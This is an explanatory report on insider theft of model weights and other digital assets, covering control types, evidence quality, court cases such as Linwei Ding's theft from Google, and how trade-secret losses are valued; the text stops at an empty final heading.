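# How well insider-threat controls protect model weights and other valuable digital assets

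## What is insider theft of a digital asset, and what would show that a control works?

Insider theft of a digital asset happens when someone an organisation has trusted with access takes valuable data without permission. The data may be source code, a customer list, a chip design or, of most concern to AI developers, the weights of a trained model. Companies try to prevent such thefts with background checks, limits on access, monitoring, audits and ways for colleagues to report suspicions. It is hard to tell whether any of these controls work, partly because thieves hide what they do and partly because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

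### Insiders and their access

An insider is anyone an organisation has given access to its premises, systems or information, such as an employee, contractor or partner. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term similarly but includes people who had access in the past. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what the vetting and supervision of staff can teach about untrustworthy AI systems, uses the word only for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The broader definition suits a study of controls better because controls apply to all staff, most of whom will never steal anything.

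Some insiders also have privileged access, meaning permission that ordinary users lack to administer systems, change their settings or grant access to others. Access of every kind tends to grow. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which people who move to a new role keep the access rights from their old one. Exfiltration is moving data without permission out of the systems where its owner keeps it. An engineer who opens a confidential file at work has not exfiltrated any data, though she may remember what she read.

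Martin and Mercer classify insiders by, among other things, how deliberate the act is and how far an outsider directs it. Some insiders steal on their own initiative, to sell the data or take it to a new job. Others steal because a competitor or foreign state has recruited or threatened them. Careless insiders steal nothing but make it easier for someone else to steal. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers about 1,100 people, judging by its percentages. It counts 157 insiders (14.0%) whom outsiders recruited or induced, and 238 (21.3%) who colluded with at least one outsider. Only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, which doesn't fit the popular picture of the embittered employee well, although case files can only include signs that somebody noticed.

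These differences affect which controls could work. Someone who steals for gain can weigh the reward against the chance of getting caught, so raising that chance may deter him. Someone threatened by a foreign intelligence service also has to weigh that threat against the danger of getting caught. A careless person doesn't weigh the risks, so only a barrier or better habits will help. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned to harmful acts after they joined, which limits what screening at recruitment can achieve.

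### What sets a copy apart from stolen cash

An engineer who steals a file by copying it leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not reveal the theft the way counting a till reveals missing cash. The owner can learn of the theft only from traces of the copying, such as a log entry or a colleague's report, or from the copy turning up somewhere else.

The loss may also be complete as soon as the copy exists. Police can sometimes recover stolen money, but a thief can make more copies of a file before anyone starts looking for it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly. A thief gains little if the company stops him before he passes the file on, or if the file is encrypted and he lacks the key, but the owner can rarely prove that no other copy exists. Catching an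 embezzler after a month prevents whatever thefts he would have committed in the following years, whereas catching someone a month after he copied a complete set of weights may not reduce the loss.

### Weights and insights as things to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Two features make them easier to guard than most secrets. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, as RAND points out, so a company can watch for large transfers. And although many people and programs use the weights, few need to copy them, because most uses can go through an interface that returns the model's answers without releasing the file. The model's architecture, the structure laid down before training, is much smaller, and RAND notes that an engineer could carry it out of the building from memory.

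Architecture falls under what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memory. The report says that how easily an insight can be stolen depends on how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it resides, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. For example, a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is harder to steal unnoticed than a tuning trick that can be described in two sentences.

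Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, can't protect a secret that small, but it could make stealing weights take months instead of minutes.

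Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in what they give the thief. A weight file provides what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". An insight can improve every later generation of models, but only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a company that loses its weights may also lose some of its insights, even if it guards them.

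### Controls and the outcomes they should change

A control against insider theft can aim to deter it, prevent it, detect it or reduce the harm it does. ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025), a white paper from a US working group on insider risk, includes all four purposes. Sorting controls this way is useful here because a study could look for a different change for each purpose. Martin and Mercer define deterrence as influencing the intentions of would-be offenders, which for insiders means making them feel vulnerable to detection. Security manuals often omit deterrence and sort controls into preventive, detective and corrective, as O'Reilly's *Protecting Data and the Places Where Data Resides* does.

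| Purpose | Examples | What should change if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Least privilege (each person has only the access that the present task needs); multi-party authorization (a sensitive action needs the approval of at least one other person); egress limits | Fewer attempts succeed |
| Deter | Announced audits; monitoring that staff know about | Fewer people try |
| Detect | Analysis of logs; reporting channels; decoy files (false documents that reveal unauthorised interest in anyone who opens them) | More thefts come to light, and sooner |
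| Limit damage | Dividing secrets among separate teams; cutting off access at the first sign of theft | Each theft costs less |

One control can serve several purposes. For example, monitoring that staff know about may both deter theft and detect it, which would lower the number of recorded cases through deterrence and raise it through detection.

The outcomes that matter are the number of thefts, the time until someone detects them and the amount lost. Much of what companies report doesn't measure these outcomes. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023), a review of research on security controls, included only studies that measured something of consequence to the organisation at large. This excluded tests of whether an anti-virus program recognises a particular strain of malware. By the same standard, the number of alarms raised or training courses completed is a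 poor measure of theft.

Even the right outcome measures can be misleading. Time to detection can be measured only for detected thefts, so a new control that uncovers old cases will make the average longer. The amount lost is fairly clear in embezzlement cases, where the fraud examiners' survey records it, but is disputed when the owner still has the original.

### Why thefts are hard to count

The number of thefts on record, R, is the true number N multiplied by the share that comes to light, d:

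R = N × d

An organisation usually knows only R, the number of thefts it records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company suffers ten thefts a year and discovers 20% of them, so it records two. It then installs monitoring that reduces thefts to six and raises the share discovered to 50%, so it records three. Actual thefts have fallen by 40%, but recorded thefts have risen by 50%. The record can also make a failed control look successful. If thieves respond to the monitoring with quieter methods, so that ten thefts continue and only 10% are discovered, recorded thefts fall from two to one. Martin and Mercer think that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as evidence that it isn't happening.

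Staged incidents avoid this problem because the people who stage them know how many there were. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sent employees three messages modelled on real recruitment approaches by foreign adversaries, each more explicit than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate at no more than 39%. A security department that relied on such reports would have missed at least three in five approaches.

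The rarity of insider theft also makes it hard to show that a control works. *Tackling the Insider Threat*, a report that combines a literature review with a survey of experts, describes malicious insiders as "statistically rare yet potentially devastating". In another invented example, a firm has 5,000 people, and one in a thousand steals each year. The firm should expect five thefts a year, but chance alone will give it two or fewer in about one year out of eight, so a year with few thefts after a new control is introduced is weak evidence that the control works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of thefts at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 47,000 staff-years in each of two groups, assuming every theft is discovered. If only one in five is discovered, it would need about 235,000 in each group.

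No AI developer could run such a trial alone. Fields where misconduct is more common, or where auditors can measure it directly, have better evidence, but it is unclear how much of it applies to a few engineers with access to a few very valuable files.

### Ranking the evidence

A randomised trial is the best guide to whether a control reduces theft. Researchers assign the control at random, so the people or offices with it differ from those without it only by chance. The next best guide is a natural experiment, in which something like a change in the law or an official lottery imposes a control on some but not others, for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Researchers then have to argue that the two groups were otherwise alike, and they may be wrong.

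Case collections, such as the Carnegie Mellon figures, are good evidence of how thefts happen because they describe real cases. But they are weak evidence on prevention, because they omit both the thefts that nobody found and the ones that a control stopped. Some surveys compare victims that had a control with victims that did not, which helps, but organisations that choose a control usually differ in other ways too.

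In a simulation, people play the thief or researchers model one. MITRE (2024) compared participants in benign, malicious and "super malicious" roles, and collected over 10 terabytes of data on their computer use during the week of the task and the weeks before and after. Researchers can observe every act in such a study, including those a real thief would hide. But participants told to play a thief do not risk their careers or prison, which is a weakness of this method.

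Theoretical models can be even more misleading. Woods and Seymour discuss an analysis of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic security controls, that used four hypothetical firms and 200 randomly selected software vulnerabilities. The scheme's controls at least partly mitigated 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that could have affected the firms. But the analysis assumed that firms install updates promptly, and its random sample does not reflect how real attackers choose vulnerabilities. Only about 5% are ever used in an attack.

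Expert judgement ranks last among the kinds of evidence, but it makes up most of the evidence on model weights. RAND's security levels, which grade a developer's defences by the attacker they should stop, draw mainly on interviews with 32 experts, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' work on insights drew on 20. These experts may know of attacks that never became public, but their agreement that a measure should work is weaker evidence than a count of thefts before and after its introduction.

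The order has exceptions. MITRE's staged messages are better evidence of how often staff report an approach than any collection of solved cases could be, because solved cases are often ones that somebody reported.

### The state of the evidence

Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence", and they call the evidence on the nature and origins of insider risk "flimsy". Martin speaks from experience, having once headed the British government's protective security agency, but the paper is mainly about AI and does not back this assessment with a tally of studies. Saddiqa et al. (2025), who systematically reviewed the literature on the psychology of insider threats, also report research gaps and a need for stronger theory.

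Woods and Seymour looked at security controls in general and found 18 studies that linked them to outcomes in real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They report that none was a randomised trial. The measures with the strongest results were reducing the number of places where an attacker can get in (which includes "hardening", the removal or locking down of unneeded features) and installing security updates quickly. Both mainly concern outside attackers.

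There is much less evidence for the controls that bear most on insiders. The review included two studies of privileged access management. One, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared firms' answers to a questionnaire with their insurance claims. Firms that reported managing privileged access were 2.92 times less likely to make a claim, the second-highest figure after hardening, at 5.58. The other, by IBM, ranked the broader category of identity and access management only twelfth among the factors that reduced the cost of a data breach. Monitoring was associated with fewer claims and lower costs, again based only on questionnaire data.

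Marsh tested each control separately, so the 2.92 can't be read as the effect of the control alone. A firm that manages privileged access carefully may have a good record because of other things it does carefully. Woods and Seymour give an example. Firms that require a second proof of identity at login paid ransoms in 69% of cases, against 81% for firms that do not. A login check has no obvious bearing on whether a firm can recover its files, so general competence would better explain the difference.

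They also warn of a "searchlight effect", in which researchers study what they can measure from outside, such as the configuration of a web server, and seldom study internal controls that they can examine only with a company's cooperation. The shortage of findings on internal controls is therefore not evidence that those controls fail. The positive findings are also limited evidence about theft by staff, because these studies measured insurance claims, breach costs, ransomware, infected devices and compromised accounts, and the review reports no separate result for insiders.

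## How have insiders taken digital assets in the cases on record?

Court cases supply most of the public evidence on how insiders steal digital assets. CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began collecting them in the early 2000s. By 2011 it had more than 550 cases of insider crime, over 80 of them thefts of intellectual property. In most of those thefts, the insider took material that his job already allowed him to read, often shortly before leaving for another job. A few cases at AI developers have come to light since 2011.

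### Two patterns of theft

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 thefts using court records and news reports. The sample includes only thefts that were committed and prosecuted in the United States and left enough documents for the researchers to reconstruct events. Insiders took software or source code in 31% of the cases and product information, such as designs or formulas, in another 31%. They took business plans and customer lists less often. None of the cases involved model weights, but an engineer who takes source code to a rival is more like the thief an AI developer fears than a clerk who embezzles cash is.

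The researchers sorted the thieves into two patterns. One, the "Entitled Independent" (27 cases), acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or side business. He has worked on a product for years and regards it as partly his own. He takes a copy after his employer refuses him a raise or transfer and a competitor makes him an offer. Of these thieves, 37% had no specific plan for the information and took it in case they ever needed it.

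In the "Ambitious Leader" pattern (21 cases), someone recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as building a competing product. In one case, a department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents, then submitted the whole group's resignation letters over a weekend. The leader can also be an outsider, which explains why only about 19% of the 48 thieves colluded with another insider. All 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company fit this pattern.

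| Share of cases | Entitled Independent | Ambitious Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% |
| Stole from own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Had helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |

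With groups this small, a single case shifts a percentage by four or five points. The figures also fit the idea of entitlement less well than the label suggests. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that Entitled Independents are more likely than Ambitious Leaders to steal work they helped to develop, but in their own count the Ambitious Leaders were more likely to do so. Their 60% figure for the independents also includes those who had signed an agreement about who owned the intellectual property, which is poor evidence that someone felt entitled to the work. Interviews in some of the cases do support the idea, so it may well describe certain thieves, but an employer shouldn't expect it to describe most of them.

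### Access and channels

Almost three-quarters of the 48 thieves had authorised access to the information when they stole it, compared with 31% of the insiders across all the crimes in CERT's database. None of the 48 used privileged access to commit the theft, though insiders with such access have taken secrets from the US National Security Agency, the CIA and Trenchant, a developer of hacking tools. Controls that limit people to the files they need for their work would not have stopped the typical thief in the CERT sample, an ordinary user whose job required the files he took.

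Limits on access made some thefts harder. In 52% of the Ambitious Leader cases, the main insider could reach only part of what he wanted and had to recruit colleagues or find a pretext for more access. One woman asked her supervisor to put her on a special project a few weeks before she left the country with a company laptop full of documents. Each extra step gave the employer a chance to notice. But in every case in the sample, the employer missed that chance or acted too late to avoid a crime, so the sample can't show how often limited access makes a would-be thief give up.

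Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, examined how insiders took the data. Of the 64 intellectual property cases then in the database, they chose 50 that were likely to have left traces monitoring software could detect. Insiders used work email in 30% of the 50 cases, removable media such as CDs and USB sticks in 30%, and remote access to the network in 28%. In ten cases, they carried data out on laptops. Many insiders used more than one method, and 47% of the thefts by email also involved another, most often a laptop.

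Few of these methods required much skill. Some insiders emailed documents from a work account to a competitor. Only three sent files out through other network routes, such as a file-transfer program, and they were among the more technically skilled. Hanley and colleagues found clear evidence of concealment in six of the 50 cases. They found physical removal, such as carrying out printed documents, in only four. However, they had deliberately selected cases with digital traces, so that figure is weak evidence of how common theft on paper is.

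The findings on channels apply only partly to AI developers. Email can carry a description of a training method or a few files of code as easily as a customer list, but not a full set of weights. Hanley and colleagues found that insiders stole business plans almost entirely over the network, but relied much more on laptops and removable media for software and source code. They suggest that file size partly explains the difference. A thief who wants weights would have to use a channel with far more capacity than most of those in the CERT cases, or work slowly.

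Although the thefts in Hanley and colleagues' sample probably left digital traces, it was often people who raised the alarm. According to Moore and colleagues (2011), victims learned of many thefts from customers, from co-workers who reported something suspicious, or from the sudden appearance of a competitor. In one case, former colleagues saw a slightly modified version of their product at a trade fair. Where the researchers could identify who discovered a theft, it was a non-technical employee 72% of the time. That share would probably be lower today, because monitoring software has improved since these crimes, many of which date from when thieves still copied files to CDs.

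### Timing around resignation

Across both patterns, 56% of the thieves stole within a month of leaving, compared with 9% of insiders across all the crimes in CERT's database. This makes sense because an embezzler needs to keep his job to go on stealing, while someone who copies files for a new employer has a deadline. When they stole, 65% of the thieves had already accepted another job or started a competing company.

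Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, tried to measure the timing more exactly, to help employers decide how far back to check the activity of people who resign. Of 93 intellectual property cases then in the database, only 26 fitted their criteria and had reliable dates. For each one they counted the days between the last known theft and the insider's departure, then fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, the share of last thefts that fall within the final *d* days of employment is

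share = 1 − (1 − 0.02049)^*d*

For 60 days this gives about 71%, close to the 70% the researchers report from a simulation based on the curve. They put the share for a three-week window at just over 30%.

The 70% comes from the fitted curve and is not a count of real cases, although the paper's conclusion encourages readers to take it as one. The curve matched the 26 cases poorly. According to a standard test, data drawn from such a curve would have only a 1.7% chance of differing from it as much as the real cases did. The researchers acknowledge that the curve could be wrong and call their results preliminary.

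Moore and colleagues' choice of cases matters more for anyone guarding model weights. Every insider in the sample had left the company before it discovered the theft, so the 70% excludes thieves who stayed. It also describes each thief's last theft, which may come long after the first. Moore and colleagues assume that most of the harm occurs after the insider leaves, so an employer who discovers any theft before then can still prevent most of the harm. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer who plans to use stolen designs at his next job, but not if he has already sent a copy to someone else.

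### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented theft from an AI developer, and it began long before he resigned. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Justice Department's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the means of training a large model, namely the chips and networking hardware in Google's AI supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets the department lists do not include any model's weights.

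While still at Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company around June 2022, and by early 2023 he was setting up one of his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors have used different measures for the amount taken. The Wire China reports an allegation of over 1,200 documents totalling more than 14,000 pages, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial. The Justice Department says the trial evidence supported a figure of 2,000 pages.

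Several controls failed. Access restrictions did little to prevent the theft because Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the infrastructure. A Justice Department official said that he had "abused his privileged access", but the department describes nothing that required an administrator's powers. Google also had data-loss-prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports prosecutors' allegation that Ding evaded it by changing the format of the material before uploading it. Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's badge while he was in China promoting his company, so that Google's building-entry records would make him appear to be at the office.

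According to prosecutors, Google found the uploads when it searched the history of his network activity, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Earlier that month, it had questioned him about a more recent upload, and he had assured the company that he had deleted the files. Google's logs had held evidence of the main theft for months before the company had a reason to search them. A check of his last 60 days would have missed the main uploads, which had stopped about eight months before he resigned. It might also have missed the December download, since copying files from a personal account to a personal computer need not involve an employer's network.

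In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for the offence. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which NDTV Profit puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts at $2,500.

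Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at sentencing, but his August ruling described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If the second description is fair, the case raises more concern about Google's controls, because a feeble effort went unnoticed for about 19 months.

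An earlier theft from Google followed the CERT pattern more closely. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving car project who later became an executive at Uber, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server protected by a password he was authorized to have. Prosecutors argued that he took a trade secret "on his way out the door", according to the Justice Department. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

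### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused one of its own engineers of a theft just before resignation. In a lawsuit that it brought in August 2025, it alleges that Xuechen Li sold millions of dollars' worth of xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files a few days before he resigned. xAI says that it discovered the copying later, when it reviewed its security logs. If that is right, the company's software recorded the transfer without blocking it, and nobody read the record until Li had gone. The share sales and the new job look like warning signs in hindsight, but plenty of honest engineers sell shares and change employers.

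In October 2026, OpenAI alleged that someone had taken files to Apple. The same month, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder found during a sweep of a room. Both matters are still allegations. The recorder is unusual among these cases because it would capture conversation, which neither an egress limit nor a log of file transfers would detect. Conversations can reveal algorithmic insights, so a developer that monitors only its network remains exposed to this kind of theft.

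### Leaks of model weights

In two known cases, people outside the developer leaked model weights that it had authorised them to have. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had controlled who received a copy but had no technical means of controlling what recipients did with it.

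The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a version of one of the company's older models. In both cases, the recipients were insiders in the broad sense because the developer had given them access, though it did not employ them.

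People learned of both leaks because the weights appeared in public. A thief working for a competitor or a foreign state would have no reason to publish them. As of October 2026, no employee is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models).

### What cases of caught thieves cannot show

A theft enters CERT's collection only if someone discovers it, the victim reports it and a prosecutor takes it to court. Most incidents never reach court. Hanley and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which organisations said they had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Companies may be especially reluctant to go to court when a trial would draw attention to the secret. Moore and colleagues (2011) warn that nobody can confidently generalise their findings to other thefts of the same kind.

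This kind of selection could produce some of the patterns in the data, such as the clustering of thefts around resignation. A company has more reason to examine the laptop of an engineer who leaves for a rival than the laptops of those who stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 insiders steal, 50 in their last month at the company and 50 at other times. If the company discovers 40% of the last-month thefts but only 10% of the others, it will know of 20 and 5. Last-month thefts would then make up 80% of the known cases, though their true share is 50%.

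The lack of privileged users among the 48 thieves is just as ambiguous. Administrators may seldom steal intellectual property, or they may be good at hiding their thefts, since some can alter the logs that would expose them. The researchers also had no comparison group of honest employees, so their figures can't show how much more likely a departing engineer is to steal than one who stays.

It is similarly unclear why there is no case on record of an employee stealing model weights. Developers may have guarded their weights well, or few employees may have tried to take them. An employee may also have succeeded without the developer knowing, or the developer may know and have chosen not to say.

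## How is a loss measured when the owner still has the original?

When a thief copies a company's file, the company can still use, sell and improve the original, so its loss isn't simply the value of what the thief took, as it would be with cash. Owners and courts choose among several measures, which can give very different results. In one American trade secrets lawsuit, an expert witness estimated that the same misuse had cost the owner $8.5 million in profits and saved the other company about $285 million in research. A company deciding how much to spend on controls needs to know which measure a loss figure uses.

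### What each measure counts

Development cost is what the owner spent to create the asset. The owner can usually document this amount from its accounts, but it would have spent the money with or without a theft, and it still has the asset. Cost can also be a poor guide to value, because a training run that produces a useless model may cost as much as one that produces a good model.

Avoided development cost is what a thief or buyer would have had to spend to develop the stolen asset independently, which can be lower than the owner's cost. *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit by the software company Epic Systems against Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company whose employee had taken thousands of files. TCS's expert argued for cutting the figure by 30–40% because labour was cheaper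 where TCS did its work. The measure also assumes that the thief would otherwise have developed the asset, so it overstates the saving if the thief would have gone without it or waited for a free equivalent.

The owner's lost profit is the margin on sales it would have made without the theft. This is closest to the everyday meaning of a loss, but it depends on a guess about sales that never happened. It can also be zero, for example if a foreign intelligence service runs a stolen model in secret and takes no customers from the developer.

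When a publicly traded company discloses a theft, the fall in its share price reflects what investors expect the theft to cost, including future lawsuits and damage to its reputation. This measure exists only for thefts that become public, and the effect is hard to detect at a large company. A loss of $500 million is 0.05% of the value of a $1 trillion company, and its shares can easily move by more than that on an ordinary day.

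A reasonable licence fee is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing owner for permission to use the asset. It should be at least what the owner expects to lose by sharing the asset, and at most what the buyer saves by not developing it. An owner that would never license the asset to a rival has no contracts to base the fee on, so any estimate depends on a hypothetical negotiation.

The payment to the thief is a real price, but it mostly reflects how little the thief will accept. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, offered an engineer at its rival Motorola 600,000 shares, later worth roughly $2.5 million, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). He helped Hytera recruit two more engineers, who downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents. Hytera avoided $73.6 million in research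 costs, about 30 times the value of the first engineer's shares.

The cost of investigation and response includes forensic analysis, legal advice and system repairs, and is easy to prove with invoices. However, an undiscovered theft costs nothing by this measure, and a company that barely investigates will appear to have lost little.

These measures exclude harm to third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model, unless the owner has to compensate them.

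### Damages in civil cases

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in US federal courts and combines several of these measures. An owner can recover its actual loss plus any "unjust enrichment" (the thief's unfair gain) not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, the court can order the thief to pay a reasonable royalty, in effect a licence fee set after the fact. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award a further sum of up to twice that amount as punishment.

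Hytera sold radios containing Motorola's code for years, and the copied code even had small errors in the same places as the original. The trial judge found that the theft had cost Motorola $86.2 million in profits and saved Hytera $73.6 million in research costs. Hytera had also made $135.8 million in profit between May 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect, and June 2019.

Adding up all three figures would count some of the money twice. The jury added Hytera's savings on research to its profits, for a total of $209.4 million, but the judge removed the savings because they were already included in the profits. A single radio sale can also appear in both the thief's profits and the owner's lost profits. The Seventh Circuit held that an owner is entitled to either the thief's whole profit from the theft or the owner's own loss plus any further gain to the thief, whichever is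 larger. Here the second amount was larger, at $159.8 million. But Motorola had not appealed for the difference, so the court left the award at $135.8 million, plus $271.6 million in punitive damages.

### The dispute over avoided costs

Appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover avoided development costs. In the case with the $285 million estimate, Syntel, a former subcontractor of the software company TriZetto, kept using TriZetto's trade secrets after TriZetto withdrew permission. The jury awarded TriZetto the full avoided cost, but in 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the award. It reasoned that TriZetto's lost profits already accounted for what Syntel had gained, because the secrets were still commercially valuable to TriZetto. Paying TriZetto the development cost as well would have left it with both the secrets and the money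 needed to create them.

An owner who catches the thief early may recover little under this rule. Smolowe and colleagues describe a Chinese glass company that obtained a confidential report from a former employee of PPG, an American manufacturer. The report covered a new plastic that PPG had developed for aircraft windows. A subcontractor alerted PPG, and the glass company never profited from the report. Applying Pennsylvania law, the Third Circuit still upheld $8.8 million in avoided costs, which the trial court had trebled to $26.4 million. It held that avoided costs can count as a benefit, as profits do. If only lost profits had counted, the glass company might have owed nothing.

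In Motorola's case, the Seventh Circuit agreed with the Second Circuit that an owner can recover avoided costs only when the theft harms it beyond its actual loss. But the court found such harm because Hytera had used the secrets to develop its own product, which made them less valuable to Motorola. Many commercial thefts would meet that condition, because the thieves steal to build something.

The Fifth Circuit went further in November 2025, in a case that Computer Sciences Corporation brought against TCS. It allowed owners to recover avoided costs whenever the thief gains a benefit, but warned against compensating the owner twice when a court also orders the thief to stop using the secret (Faegre Drinker, *Fifth Circuit Provides Guidance on Damages and Injunctive Relief Under the DTSA*, 2025). The thief would then be paying the full cost of developing something it can't use. TCS owed $56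 million in unjust enrichment and $112 million as punishment. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 15 June 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory*, 2026), so the value of a stolen secret still depends partly on where in the United States the owner sues.

TriZetto's case also shows how much a single measure of loss can vary. After a second trial on damages, TriZetto won $70 million for lost profits, according to the law firm Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)*. That is about eight times its expert's first estimate. The first jury had also set a royalty of $142,427,596 under New York law, according to Justia's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto Grp* (2023). The royalty is exactly half the award for avoided costs, so the jury probably derived one from the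 other, and the royalty shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

| Measure | TriZetto's secrets | Motorola's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided development cost | $285 million | $73.6 million |
| Owner's lost profit | $8.5 million, then $70 million on retrial | $86.2 million |
| Thief's profit | – | $135.8 million |
| Reasonable royalty | $142.4 million | Not at issue |

Motorola's figures differ by less than a factor of two, while TriZetto's differ by a factor of more than 30. This is probably because Hytera sold a rival product for years, which gave the lost sales time to reach the same scale as the research cost, whereas TriZetto's first estimate of lost profits covered only the work Syntel did with the secrets. A theft of model weights would probably look more like TriZetto's case if the thief used them quietly. If the thief published them, the developer could argue that the secret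 had lost its value, and even the Second Circuit would allow avoided costs for that kind of harm.

### Loss in criminal sentencing

The US sentencing guideline for theft and fraud, §2B1.1, recommends longer sentences for larger losses. Under its 2019 wording, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a judge need only make a reasonable estimate of the loss. For trade secrets, the estimate can use either the cost of developing the information or the amount by which the crime reduced its value.

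These alternatives can differ greatly when the owner keeps the original. Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, stole documents for a company she had helped found, and pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Nobody disputed that GlaxoSmithKline had suffered no actual monetary loss. Prosecutors still asked for a longer sentence because the guideline also covered losses a defendant intended to cause, but the trial judge refused. Linwei Ding's recommended sentencing range of zero to six months similarly suggests that his judge counted little or no loss from the theft of Google's files.

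A judge who does count a large loss needs evidence for it. Orrick's *Proving "Loss" Under the Economic Espionage Act* describes a case in which the Seventh Circuit vacated a three-year sentence because the $12 million loss figure behind it lacked factual support.

The guideline treats response costs differently depending on the crime. For offences under the main federal computer-crime statute, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's text counts any reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the data, even if the offender could not have foreseen it. The loss figure for an insider who breaks into a system may therefore consist largely of the victim's response costs. The Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) summarises an amendment that will raise the dollar amounts in the guideline's loss table with inflation on 1 November 2026, so a given loss may count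 for slightly less.

The economists Reid and Searle, with the legal scholar Saurabh Vishnubhakat, collected the valuations from more than a decade of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the law prosecutors used against Ding. The typical valuation was low, on the order of $5 million, but the highest reached $250 million. The values followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. This fits Gibrat's law, which predicts such a distribution when things grow by random percentages that don't depend on how large they already are.

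The study found no notable difference among the estimates from different valuation methods. This may still be compatible with the 30-fold gap in TriZetto's case, because averages across many cases can be similar even if two methods would disagree badly about any one secret. Prosecutors may also choose whichever method gives a figure they can prove. The study covers only thefts that prosecutors took up, so $5 million is a poor guess for a set of frontier model weights.

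### What surveys of insider costs count

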